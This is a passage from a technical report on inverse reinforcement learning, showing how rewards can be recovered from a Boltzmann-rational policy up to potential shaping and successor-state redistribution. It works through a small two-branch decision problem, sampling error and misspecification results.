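# Recovering Rewards from Boltzmann Policies over Optimal Q-Values

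## The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals, in the form of a reward function, from its behaviour. A reward function attaches a number to each thing that can happen. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down this function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. Economists had by then worked for a decade on a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice, which aims to recover people's preferences from their choices over time. Part of the interest is practical, since a good reward function is often hard to write by hand. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify a model of route preferences for Google Maps, fitted to 110 million trips,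 as the largest published application.

To infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, an observer must assume something about how the agent turns rewards into actions. The assumption here is that the agent is a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, which knows how good each action is but chooses with some randomness. Its choice probabilities follow an exponential formula that makes better actions more likely and leaves every action possible. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this behaviour determines the reward up to two kinds of change. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, where γ is the discount factor, s and s' are the current and next states, and Φ is a function of states that is zero wherever an episode ends. Successor-state redistribution moves reward between the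 possible outcomes of an action without changing the average.

### Markov decision processes and optimal values

A Markov decision process models a sequence of choices using a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. In state s the agent picks an action a, and the process moves to a next state s' with probability P(s'|s,a), which depends only on s and a. Each move gives a real-valued reward R(s,a,s'), which can depend on the state, the action and the next state. Some states are terminal, meaning the episode stops there. Skalse and colleagues treat a terminal state as one that leads back to itself forever with zero reward, so the same formulas cover episodes that end and episodes that do not.

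The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.5 a reward of 2 one step ahead is worth 1 now. The agent's return is the sum of its discounted rewards. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected return from every state.

Two functions summarise how good things are under optimal behaviour. The optimal Q-function Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal value V*(s) is the largest Q*(s,a) over the actions available in s. The Bellman optimality equation ties them together:

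Q*(s,a) = Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) [ R(s,a,s') + γ V*(s') ],  where V*(s') = max_b Q*(s',b).

The equation has exactly one solution, although Q* appears on both sides. If two guesses at Q* differ by at most d in any entry, their largest values in each state also differ by at most d, so applying the right-hand side to both guesses leaves them at most γd apart. Since γ < 1, repeating this step brings all guesses to the same fixed point. Each reward function therefore has one optimal Q-function, and the forward direction, from rewards to behaviour, is unambiguous.

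The optimal advantage A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) measures how much worse action a is than the best action in state s. It is zero for the best actions and negative for all others.

One more quantity matters a great deal later. The next state s' enters the Bellman equation only through an average, so the equation depends on R only through the expected reward

r(s,a) = Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) R(s,a,s').

Replacing R(s, a, s') with r(s, a), its average over next states, leaves Q* unchanged, so many papers drop s' and write rewards as functions of state and action. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) keeps s' because the replacement is guaranteed to preserve Q* only under the transition probabilities used to compute r. Two rewards with equal averages under those probabilities can have quite different averages under others.

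### The demonstrator

A perfectly optimal agent is a poor source of information about rewards because, ties aside, it always takes the same action in a given state. An observer learns which action is best, but not by how much. Rawat and Rust also describe a statistical problem. People in the same recorded state do different things, but a deterministic policy gives probability zero to all but one of those choices.

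The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator avoids both difficulties by choosing at random according to

π(a|s) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s,b)).

The operation on the right is the softmax, which exponentiates each number in a list and divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1. The inverse temperature β > 0 sets how strongly differences in value affect the probabilities. When β is close to 0, the demonstrator picks almost uniformly, and as β grows, it approaches an optimal policy. For two actions a and b in the same state, the ratio of their probabilities is exp(β(Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b))), so at β = 1 an action worth one unit more is about 2.72 times as likely.

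Only differences between Q*-values within a state affect the policy. If Q*(s,a) rose by 5 for every action a in a state s, each exponential would grow by the same factor, which would cancel. Skalse and colleagues therefore write the definition with A* in place of Q*, which gives the same probabilities.

Choice data also identify only the product of the inverse temperature β and the reward scale (Pitis, 2026, *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*). Doubling every reward doubles Q*, and halving β then leaves the policy unchanged. An estimate of how "rational" someone is therefore means little until we fix the units of reward.

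The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses actions by a softmax over Q*, the value of acting optimally from the next step onwards. But the demonstrator will keep making mistakes at later steps, and Q* doesn't account for them. The main rival model, the soft-optimal demonstrator, also chooses by a softmax, but its value recursion uses a log-sum-exp instead of the maximum.

### Where the model comes from

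In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir replaced the single reward function that earlier algorithms returned with a probability distribution over reward functions. They motivated this with a four-state process in which the same policy makes sense whether the reward is at the second, third or fourth state. To apply Bayes' theorem, they needed the probability of each observed action under each candidate reward. They assumed that the expert is trying to maximise its total reward, and so is not deliberately exploring. They also assumed that its policy does not change with time or past events, which let them multiply the probabilities of separate observations. They made the probability of a single observation proportional to exp(αQ*(s,a)), where α, written β in this report, represents the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to pick good actions. The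 name "Boltzmann" comes from statistical physics, where the Boltzmann distribution makes low-energy states exponentially more common. High value here corresponds to low energy.

They justified the formula briefly, arguing that a larger Q* should make an action more likely and that the exponential form meets the assumptions and is easy to work with. Their experiments did not depend on the formula being literally true. One simulated expert was a learning algorithm that they stopped before it converged, and the other planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, so neither drew its actions from a softmax over Q*.

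The 2007 paper writes the normaliser of the likelihood as a constant, although the sum over actions depends on Q* and therefore on the candidate reward. Later papers, such as Brown and Niekum's *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) and Topper, Velasquez and Atia's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024), write out the sum, which is the version in use now.

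The exponential choice rule is much older than its use with Q*. Pitis traces it to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who in 1959 built a theory of choice on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that the ratio between the probabilities of two options should not depend on which other options are available. Suppose this ratio is an increasing function ψ of only the difference in value between the two options. With three options, the ratio of the first to the third must equal the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third. This means ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), and the only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, which gives the softmax.

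Economists derived the same formula from random-utility theory, which Daniel McFadden developed in 1973. In this theory, people always take the option they like best, but part of their preference is hidden from the observer. If the hidden components are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell shape that arises in the study of extreme values), the observer sees softmax frequencies. John Rust extended the theory to sequences of decisions in 1987, which led to the soft-optimal model rather than the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. Rust's decision maker sees the hidden components before each choice and expects new ones in future. A future state is therefore worth more than the highest average value of any single action there, because the decision maker will be able to pick whichever action is best once the new components are known. Calculating that value gives the log-sum-exp,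 and hence the soft-optimal model.

So the hard-maximum model combines the static theory's choice rule with the value function of a planner that makes no errors. The most natural interpretation is an agent that calculates Q* correctly but makes errors when it compares the options, and its plans don't account for those errors. This is a coherent but somewhat odd picture of a person, and nobody in this literature seems to have chosen the model because of it.

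The softmax has a mixed record as a description of people. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists successful uses in explaining bets and in modelling the attention of people who look at adverts. It also lists the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which it credits to the economist Gérard Debreu, among the principles that the model violates. In fact the softmax satisfies this principle, and Debreu's objection in 1960 was that the principle fails for options that resemble each other. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to drive or to catch a red bus, and a blue bus is added that differs only in its paint. The softmax gives each of the three options a third, so the predicted probability of driving falls from a half to a third, although the traveller has no new reason to avoid driving. A similar problem arises in a Markov decision process when an observer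 lists one real action under two labels and so misjudges its value.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, criticize the Boltzmann model for ignoring people's consistency over time. In their example, a person walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is better. An observer who already knows the reward and uses the Boltzmann model would still confidently predict route B on the fifth day, because the model assumes that, given the current state, past choices don't affect the next one. In *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, a model that spreads probability over whole policies predicted real players far more accurately. Laidlaw and Dragan criticized the soft version of the Boltzmann model, but the same problem affects the hard-maximum version, where choices also depend only on the current state.

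### One name for two models

As the last example suggests, "Boltzmann rationality" means different things in different papers. Laidlaw and Dragan use it for a person who follows a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its return. They identify this with the policy of a maximum-entropy agent, which is the soft-optimal demonstrator. Pitis, writing in July 2026, also uses the term for softmax policies and derives the corresponding soft Bellman equation. A month later, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used what they call the "standard Boltzmann rationality model" with the ordinary Q* in the exponent, as Ramachandran and Amir had.

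*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) models a human who shares a task with a robot and chooses actions from a Boltzmann distribution based on Q-values that account for the robot's future behaviour.

The policy formula looks the same in all of these papers, so the models have to be told apart by how each paper backs up values from the next state. A maximum over actions means the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in the sense used here, and a log-sum-exp means the soft-optimal one. The notation can also confuse readers. Rawat and Rust write β for the discount, and Skalse and Abate call β a temperature although larger values mean less noise.

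### The inverse problem

An observer knows the exact values of the demonstrator's policy π(a|s) in every non-terminal state, the transition probabilities P, the discount γ and the inverse temperature β. The observer also knows that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, but does not know the reward R. A reward is compatible if computing Q* from it and then applying the softmax gives exactly the observed policy. The inverse problem is to describe every compatible reward.

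The inverse problem asks for every reward compatible with the demonstrator's behaviour. An algorithm that returns only one has chosen among them on some basis other than the behaviour, whether or not its designer intended that. Bajgar and colleagues mention one reason that several rewards can fit the same behaviour. Their expert's decisions depend only on the average reward of each state and action, so demonstrations can give information only about that average.

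Each of the known quantities is an idealisation. Knowing the policy exactly amounts to having unlimited data. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes every action with positive probability, so unlimited demonstrations cover every reachable state, whereas a perfectly optimal demonstrator may never visit some of them. Skalse and colleagues show that, compared with the policy itself, sampled trajectories lose only information about the rewards of unreachable transitions. With a small data set, the observer also has estimation error, in addition to the problems described below.

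Knowing β fixes the scale of the reward, for the reason Pitis gives. If β were unknown, any positive rescaling of a compatible reward would also be compatible. Knowing P and γ is a demanding requirement, since Skalse and Abate found that even mild errors in either can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

### The two-branch example

A small decision problem illustrates the forward calculation. It has three states in which the agent acts (Start, L and R) and two terminal states (T1 and T2). R means the right-hand state unless brackets follow it, in which case it means the reward function. The discount is γ = 0.5 and the inverse temperature is β = 1.

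At Start, the action "left" leads to L and "right" leads to R, both with zero reward. At L, action x ends the episode in T1 or T2 with probability 1/2 each, giving a reward of 3 in T1 and 1 in T2. Action y at L ends in T1 with a reward of 2. At R, both actions end in T1, x with a reward of 1.6 and y with a reward of −1.4. Terminal states give no further reward, and no entropy bonus for a soft-optimal agent.

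We compute Q* backwards from the end of the episode. The episode ends after the action at L or R, so Q* there is the expected reward. At L, action x has value ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2, the same as y, so V*(L) = 2. At R, the two actions have values 1.6 and −1.4, so V*(R) = 1.6. At Start, the rewards are zero, so each action's value is the discounted value of the next state, which is 0.5 × 2 = 1 for "left" and 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 for "right". The softmax turns the action values in each state into probabilities. At Start, the values differ by 0.2, so "left" has probability e^0.2 / (e^0.2 + 1) ≈ 0.550.

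| State | Action | Leads to | Reward | Q* | A* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | left | L | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.550 |
| Start | right | R | 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.450 |
| L | x | T1 or T2, ½ each | 3 or 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.500 |
| L | y | T1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.500 |
| R | x | T1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.953 |
| R | y | T1 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −3 | 0.047 |

An optimal agent in the same problem would always go left and would be indifferent between x and y at L. If it reached R, it would always take x. Its behaviour would be the same if the −1.4 were −100. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes y at R about one time in 21, but would almost never take it if the −1.4 were −100.

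The example also shows that the demonstrator doesn't account for its own slips. At R it sometimes takes the bad action, so it collects 0.953 × 1.6 − 0.047 × 1.4, or about 1.46, on average instead of 1.6. Going right is therefore worth about 0.73 to this agent, not the 0.8 it uses when choosing at Start. At L the two actions tie, so slips there don't lower its return.

Raising β to 5 increases the probability of "left" at Start to 0.731 but leaves the probabilities at L at one half, because the actions there have equal Q-values. Changing the rewards for x at L from 3 and 1 to 4 and 0 changes no probability in the table. In the inverse problem, the observer knows the table's last column, the transitions, γ and β, and must infer the rewards from them.

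## From action probabilities to optimal advantages

The observer first works one state at a time, using only the demonstrator's action probabilities and β. The transition probabilities and the discount are needed later, to turn action values into rewards. Within a state, the action probabilities and β determine all the differences between the Q*-values but not their overall level. These differences are enough to recover the optimal advantages A*, because the best action in each state has an advantage of zero.

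### What the softmax hides

Adding the same number to every Q*-value in a state leaves the policy unchanged. The inversion depends on no other change to the Q*-values doing so. Skalse and colleagues prove this as a lemma about the softmax, as do Skalse and Abate. Two lists of scores, v and w, with one score per action, give the same softmax probabilities at inverse temperature β exactly when there is a number c such that v_i = w_i + c for every action i.

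If v_i = w_i + c, the common factor exp(βc) cancels. For the other direction, suppose the probabilities agree, and write Z_v and Z_w for the two denominators. Then exp(βv_i)/Z_v = exp(βw_i)/Z_w for every i, and rearranging and taking logarithms gives

v_i − w_i = (1/β) log(Z_v / Z_w).

The right-hand side does not depend on i, so the difference between the two lists is the same for every action.

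Taking the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy shows which number the softmax hides:

(1/β) log π(a|s) = Q*(s,a) − L(s),  where L(s) = (1/β) log Σ_b exp(βQ*(s,b)).

L(s) is the log-sum-exp of the Q*-values. It only normalises the probabilities, and the demonstrator does not plan with it. The observer can't calculate L(s) without already knowing Q*, and the lemma rules out any cleverer way of extracting it, since every guess at L(s) gives Q-values that fit the probabilities in that state. But L(s) drops out when we compare two actions:

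Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b) = (1/β) log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)].

At β = 1, an action that the demonstrator takes half as often as another has an optimal Q-value log 2 ≈ 0.693 lower. A state with n actions has n − 1 independent probabilities, since they sum to 1, and n − 1 independent gaps between Q-values, so the policy contains just enough information to determine the gaps.

### How the hard maximum fixes the constant

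Subtracting V*(s) from Q*(s,a) turns the logarithmic formula into

A*(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + [L(s) − V*(s)].

The bracket is unknown, but it is the same for every action in the state. The largest advantage in s is zero, so taking the maximum of both sides over actions gives 0 = (1/β) max_b log π(b|s) + [L(s) − V*(s)], and subtracting this from the line above leaves

A*(s,a) = (1/β) [log π(a|s) − max_b log π(b|s)].

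To find an action's advantage, the observer compares its log-probability with that of the most probable action and divides by β.

Skalse and Abate reach the same conclusion by comparing two rewards that give the same policy. By the lemma, their advantages in each state can differ only by a number B(s) that doesn't depend on the action. Both sets of advantages have a maximum of zero in every state, so B(s) = 0 everywhere. The policy and A* therefore contain the same information about the reward, and we can compute either from the other if we know β.

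Two actions that tie for best have the same probability, so it doesn't matter which one the observer uses as the reference. Both get an advantage of zero. Ties need a little more care in the proof by Skalse and colleagues, who consider a softmax over the advantages of any base policy π₀, not just an optimal one. Advantages relative to π₀ average to zero when we weight the actions by π₀, so the constant comes from an average instead of a maximum:

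A_π₀(s,a) = (1/β) [log π(a|s) − Σ_b π₀(b|s) log π(b|s)].

To use this formula, an observer must know π₀. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, π₀ is an optimal policy, and the observer can identify one from the data because the most probable actions are the optimal ones. If several actions tie for most probable, there are many optimal policies, but each averages over equal log-probabilities, so the average is always the maximum log-probability.

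### Why V* stays unknown

The two-branch example shows why the observer can't go on to recover V*. Suppose that every reward for leaving L falls by 1, and that the move from Start to L now pays 0.5 instead of 0. Both actions at L are now worth 1, so V*(L) is 1 instead of 2. At Start, "left" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, as before. The gaps between action values are the same in every state, so the demonstrator behaves identically under both sets of rewards.

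This change is potential shaping with Φ(L) = 1 and Φ = 0 in the other states. Skalse and colleagues show that shaping with any Φ lowers both Q* and V* in state s by Φ(s), so the advantages don't change. Φ can take any value in a non-terminal state, so V* can too. The observer learns the difference L(s) − V*(s), which equals −(1/β) times the largest log-probability, but not L(s) or V*(s) individually.

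### The two-branch example

The observer sees the probabilities in the third column below and knows that β = 1. Taking their logarithms and subtracting the largest one in each state gives the advantages.

| State | Action | Probability | log π | A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | left | 0.550 | −0.598 | 0 |
| Start | right | 0.450 | −0.798 | −0.2 |
| L | x | 0.500 | −0.693 | 0 |
| L | y | 0.500 | −0.693 | 0 |
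| R | x | 0.953 | −0.049 | 0 |
| R | y | 0.047 | −3.049 | −3 |

These match the advantages from the forward calculation, but the original Q*-values have not been recovered. The best actions at L and R both have an advantage of zero, so the observer can't tell from the advantages at L and R alone which state is better.

The logarithms in the table come from the exact probabilities. An observer with only the three-decimal figures would get −0.201 for "right" and −3.009 for y. Rounding changes the probability of y by less than 0.0005 but shifts its advantage by about 0.009, because y is a rare action.

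### What the assumptions do

The formula requires every action to have positive probability. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an action that the demonstrator never takes would have to be infinitely worse than the best one, which is impossible with finite rewards. An exact Boltzmann-rational policy gives every action positive probability, but a data set may not include every action. An observer who watches 20 visits to R has a 38% chance of never seeing y. Skalse and Abate expect that most sensible algorithms would then treat the action as having a low but positive probability. This keeps the advantage finite, but its value depends on the probability chosen. A probability of 0.01 for y gives an advantage of −4.6, and 0.001 gives −6.9.

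If β is unknown, the observer knows the advantages only up to one positive factor that applies to the whole table. An observer who assumes β = 2 in the example would get −0.1 for "right" and −1.5 for y, which are half the true values. Their ratio is still 15, so the observer still knows that the mistake at R loses 15 times as much return as the mistake at Start. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward inferred with the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly, since the error only multiplies the reward by a positive number. Their result also allows the true β to vary with the reward, as it might if people took more care when the stakes were higher.

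This assumes that β is the same in every state. Suppose the demonstrator's β is 1 at Start and 3 at R, perhaps because the choice at R is easier to think about, and the observer assumes it is 1 everywhere. The observer then infers an advantage of −9 for y instead of −3. A policy that always goes right and then takes x loses 0.2 relative to optimal behaviour. A second policy that goes right only one time in ten but then takes y loses 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.5 × 3) = 0.17, which is slightly better. But the observer would calculate the second policy's loss as 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.5 × 9) = 0.47 and prefer the first.

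### Errors in the probabilities

In practice, an observer estimates the policy from a finite number of choices. If each estimated log-probability in a state is wrong by at most δ, the first term of the formula, (1/β) log π(a|s), is wrong by at most δ/β. The second term is also wrong by at most δ/β, because changing each log-probability by at most δ changes their maximum by at most δ. The error in A* is therefore at most 2δ/β.

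Errors close to this limit can occur. If the observer happens to see "left" and "right" equally often at Start, the estimated probabilities are both 0.5. The estimated log-probability of "left" is then too low by 0.095 and that of "right" is too high by 0.105. Because these errors have opposite signs, the estimated gap between the two actions is 0 instead of 0.2.

The bound is in terms of log-probabilities, and these are hard to estimate for rare actions. An error of 0.01 in a probability of 0.5 changes its logarithm by about 0.02, but the same error in a probability of 0.02 changes it by 0.4 or more. With two actions and n visits to a state, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly

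1 / (β √(n p (1 − p))),

where p is the probability of the worse action. After 100 visits this comes to 0.47 at R and 0.20 at Start. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 2,200 visits to R but only about 400 to Start. If the reward for y were −8.4 instead of −1.4, the demonstrator would take y about once in 22,000 visits, and the same precision would need over two million.

The rare action has the larger error in units of reward, but an observer is more likely to misjudge which action is best when two actions are nearly tied. At Start, the standard error of 0.20 is as large as the gap, so an observer who sees 100 visits will often conclude that "right" is better. At R, the standard error is 0.47 but the gap is 3, so there is no real doubt that x is better.

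For a fixed δ, a larger β tightens the bound 2δ/β, but it also makes the worse action rarer, which increases δ. If the gap is Δ, the standard error is 2 cosh(βΔ/2) / (β√n), where cosh(x) is the average of e^x and e^−x. This is smallest when βΔ is about 2.4, where the demonstrator takes the worse action about 8% of the time. The choices are mostly noise when β is much smaller, and the evidence about the gap disappears as β grows and behaviour approaches exact optimality. No single β is ideal for every state because the gaps differ.

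### Small policy errors can hide large reward errors

So far we have measured errors in A* in units of reward. An observer may care more about whether the inferred reward ranks policies correctly, which requires a different measure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain why the Euclidean distance between two rewards is unsuitable. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 produces a distant reward that ranks policies the same way, while a very small reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders.

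They use a distance called STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison", which ignores changes to a reward that don't affect how it ranks policies. Each reward is first replaced by the one with the smallest Euclidean length among all rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping and successor-state redistribution. The result is rescaled to length 1, unless it is zero, and the STARC distance is half the Euclidean distance between the two standardised rewards. It lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 exactly when the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 when one standardised reward is the negative of the other. A small STARC distance guarantees that an agent loses little, relative to the range of possible returns, by optimising one reward instead of the other.

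Theorem 72 of *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Skalse and Abate, shows that the STARC distance between the inferred reward and the true one can be 1 even when the error in the policy is arbitrarily small. The proof takes any reward R under which some policies are better than others, and compares cR with −cR for a small positive number c. These two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1 however small c is. As c shrinks, both rewards approach zero. The demonstrator's policy depends continuously on the reward, so both policies approach the policy for zero reward, under which every action is equally likely.

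The two-branch example shows how quickly this happens. Reversing the signs of all the rewards makes y the best action at R, with a value of 1.4. "Right" is then worth 0.7 at Start and "left" is worth −1.

| Rewards multiplied by | Probability of "left" at Start | Probability of x at R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.953 |
| −1 | 0.154 | 0.047 |
| 0.01 | 0.5005 | 0.5075 |
| −0.01 | 0.4958 | 0.4925 |

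The two rewards give very different behaviour at full size. When both are scaled down by a factor of 100, no action probability differs by more than 0.015 between them, and an observer would need about 4,400 visits to R before that difference amounted to two standard errors.

Skalse and Abate connect this to modelling errors as well as sampling errors. A demonstrator might behave exactly as the Boltzmann-rational model predicts, except that the policies for cR and −cR are swapped. This demonstrator's policy is always close to the model's prediction, but an observer who trusts the model will infer the opposite of the true reward in those two cases. The observer can't detect the error from the fit, because any policy that gives every action positive probability is exactly Boltzmann-rational for some reward. The theorem covers every model in which the policy depends continuously on the reward,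 so switching to the soft-optimal model doesn't solve the problem.

The theorem is compatible with the bound of 2δ/β. The advantages for the two small rewards differ by at most 0.03, so the observer's error is small in units of reward. It looks large in the STARC distance because rescaling rewards to length 1 removes the difference between weak and strong preferences. Little is at risk if someone optimises the inferred reward and applies the result at the same small stakes, but having the wrong sign could be serious if they scale the reward up or combine it with other goals.

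Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which real agents are unlikely to have. They also prove that requiring rewards to have some minimum length doesn't help, because shaping can make a reward as long as we like without affecting behaviour. In the example, we could multiply all the rewards by 0.01, subtract 100 from every reward for leaving L, and add 50 to the move from Start to L. The numbers are now large, but the demonstrator's policy is still almost uniform. For the general proof, they choose R at right angles to every reward that makes all policies equally good, then add the same long shaping term to cR and −cR. The two sums have the same length, and their STARC distance is still 1.

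A minimum on the reward's size does help if we apply it after removing shaping and redistribution. We also need a maximum, because large rewards make the policy nearly deterministic, which hides differences too. Before rescaling, the standardised rewards then form a closed and bounded set on which the policy varies continuously and no two rewards share a policy. So for any tolerance in STARC distance, a small enough policy error keeps the recovered reward within it. This argument doesn't show how small the error must be, which depends on the environment, β and the two limits.

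An observer can also tell from the policy when the problem arises. If the observer sees x and y about equally often in 4,000 visits to R, then at β = 1 the gap between their optimal Q-values is probably below about 0.06. This estimates the gap fairly precisely but does not determine which action is better.

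## From optimal advantages to every compatible reward

The observer now knows the optimal advantage of every action in every non-terminal state, but not the value of any state. Which rewards produce those advantages depends on the transition probabilities P and the discount γ. In a paper posted in 2022 and published in 2023, Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards give the same Boltzmann-rational policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and successor-state redistribution (Theorem 3.3). The proof here builds the compatible rewards directly, from a formula with one free number for each non-terminal state.

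### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 as a way to give a learning agent extra rewards for guidance without changing which behaviour is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s) for every state and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. Along a path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted additions sum to

Σ_t γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀),

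because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as the path gets longer, and it is exactly zero once the path reaches a terminal state. So the return from s₀ falls by Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Every policy loses the same amount, which is why Q* and V* both fall by Φ(s) in state s.

In effect, shaping changes when the agent receives its reward. In the earlier example with Φ(L) = 1, the agent received 0.5 on arriving at L instead of 1 on leaving it. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 0.5 now is worth the same as 1 one step later.

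The potential has to be zero at terminal states because no later step subtracts the extra reward. Suppose we set Φ(T1) = 2 and left the terminal rewards at zero. At L, action y always ends in T1 and would gain 0.5 × 2 = 1, while x ends there half the time and would gain 0.5 on average. The demonstrator would then choose x with probability 0.378 instead of 0.5.

The same rule determines whether adding a constant to every reward can affect behaviour. In a problem without terminal states, adding c to every reward is potential shaping with Φ(s) = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, as Skalse and Abate point out, so it never affects behaviour. In a problem with terminal states it can, because the constant is added more times in a longer episode. Every episode in the two-branch example lasts two steps, so adding 1 to every reward there doesn't affect behaviour. But if the demonstrator could also end the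 episode directly from Start, the extra 1 would raise the value of ending by 1 and the values of "left" and "right" by 1.5.

### Successor-state redistribution

Only the expected reward r(s,a) affects the demonstrator's choices. Skalse and colleagues use the name S'-redistribution for any change in R(s,a,s') that keeps every r(s,a) the same. In the example, x at L gives a reward of 3 in T1 and 1 in T2, which averages 2. Rewards of −10 in T1 and 14 in T2 also average 2, as do u and 4 − u for any number u. The reward for a transition that never happens can be any number. For example, a reward of a million for arriving at R after choosing "left" would not change the demonstrator's choices.

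Rewards might also be random when s, a and s' are fixed. Skalse and colleagues note that the observer then faces the same ambiguity, because the demonstrator responds only to the mean of each reward distribution.

Shaping depends on γ but not P, so *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states Ng, Harada and Russell's result for all transition probabilities. Redistribution depends on P instead. The payoffs 3 and 1 have the same average as −10 and 14 when x at L leads to T1 with probability 0.5, but with probability 0.6 the averages would be 2.2 and −0.4.

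### The theorem and a constructive proof

Fix P, γ < 1 and β > 0. The theorem is that R₁ and R₂ give the same Boltzmann-rational policy if and only if

R₂(s,a,s') = R₁(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + D(s,a,s')

for some potential Φ that is zero at terminal states and some function D whose average over next states is zero for every state and action. The Φ terms are the shaping, and D is the redistribution.

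When β is known, the policy and A* determine each other, so two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they produce the same A*. We therefore need to find all the rewards that produce a given A*.

**Building compatible rewards.** Choose any function V of states that is zero at terminal states, and set

r(s,a) = A*(s,a) + V(s) − γE[V(s')],

where E averages over the next state after taking a in s. Moving the last term to the other side gives r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] = A*(s,a) + V(s). The largest advantage in each state is zero, so the largest value of the right-hand side over actions is V(s). Hence V satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for the reward r. That equation has only one solution, so V is the optimal value under r. The optimal Q-function is then A* + V, and subtracting V leaves the advantages we started with. The reward is compatible.

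**There are no others.** Take any compatible reward, and let V* be its optimal value. The Bellman equation gives Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V*(s')], and Q* = A* + V* by the definition of the advantage, so

r(s,a) = A*(s,a) + V*(s) − γE[V*(s')].

This is the formula above with V = V*. The compatible expected rewards therefore correspond one-to-one with the choices of V.

**Comparing two compatible rewards.** Let R₁ and R₂ be compatible, with optimal values V₁ and V₂. Subtracting one formula from the other cancels A*. With Φ = V₁ − V₂, what is left is

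r₂(s,a) − r₁(s,a) = γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s).

So shaping R₁ with Φ produces a reward with the same expected values as R₂. Any remaining difference between the two has zero mean over next states, so it is a redistribution. Φ is zero at terminal states because V₁ and V₂ are both zero there.

Conversely, if R₁ is compatible and has optimal value V₁, then shaping it with any Φ and adding any D with zero mean gives a new reward whose expectation is A* + (V₁ − Φ) − γE[V₁ − Φ]. This is the formula with V = V₁ − Φ, so the new reward is also compatible.

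### Where the proof needs a unique Bellman solution

We use uniqueness only in the first step, to conclude that V is the optimal value because it solves the Bellman equation. The second step needs only that the optimal value satisfies the equation. So without uniqueness, rewards with the same policy would still differ by shaping and redistribution, but shaping a reward might change the policy.

This can happen when γ = 1. Take a single state with two actions: "stay" returns to the same state for a reward of 0, and "quit" ends the episode for a reward of −1. Staying forever is best and earns 0, so "quit" has an advantage of −1, and at β = 1 the demonstrator quits with probability 0.269. The Bellman equation is V = max(V, −1), and every V of at least −1 solves it. If we choose V = 5, the formula gives a reward of 0 for "stay" and 4 for "quit". But the most the agent can earn with these rewards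 is 4, not 5, and it can do so by quitting now or later, so the two actions tie and the demonstrator quits with probability 0.5 instead of 0.269.

With γ = 0.5, the same choice of V gives rewards of 2.5 for "stay" and 4 for "quit". Staying forever now earns 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 5, which matches V, and quitting earns 1 less.

### Compatible rewards in the two-branch example

Each row of the table takes three numbers for V and shows the expected rewards that the formula gives for the advantages found earlier.

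| V at Start, L, R | left | right | x at L | y at L | x at R | y at R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 1, 2, 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | −1.4 |
| 1, 1, 1.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | −1.4 |
| 1.7, 0, 3 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 10, −4, 6 | 12 | 6.8 | −4 | −4 | 6 | 3 |

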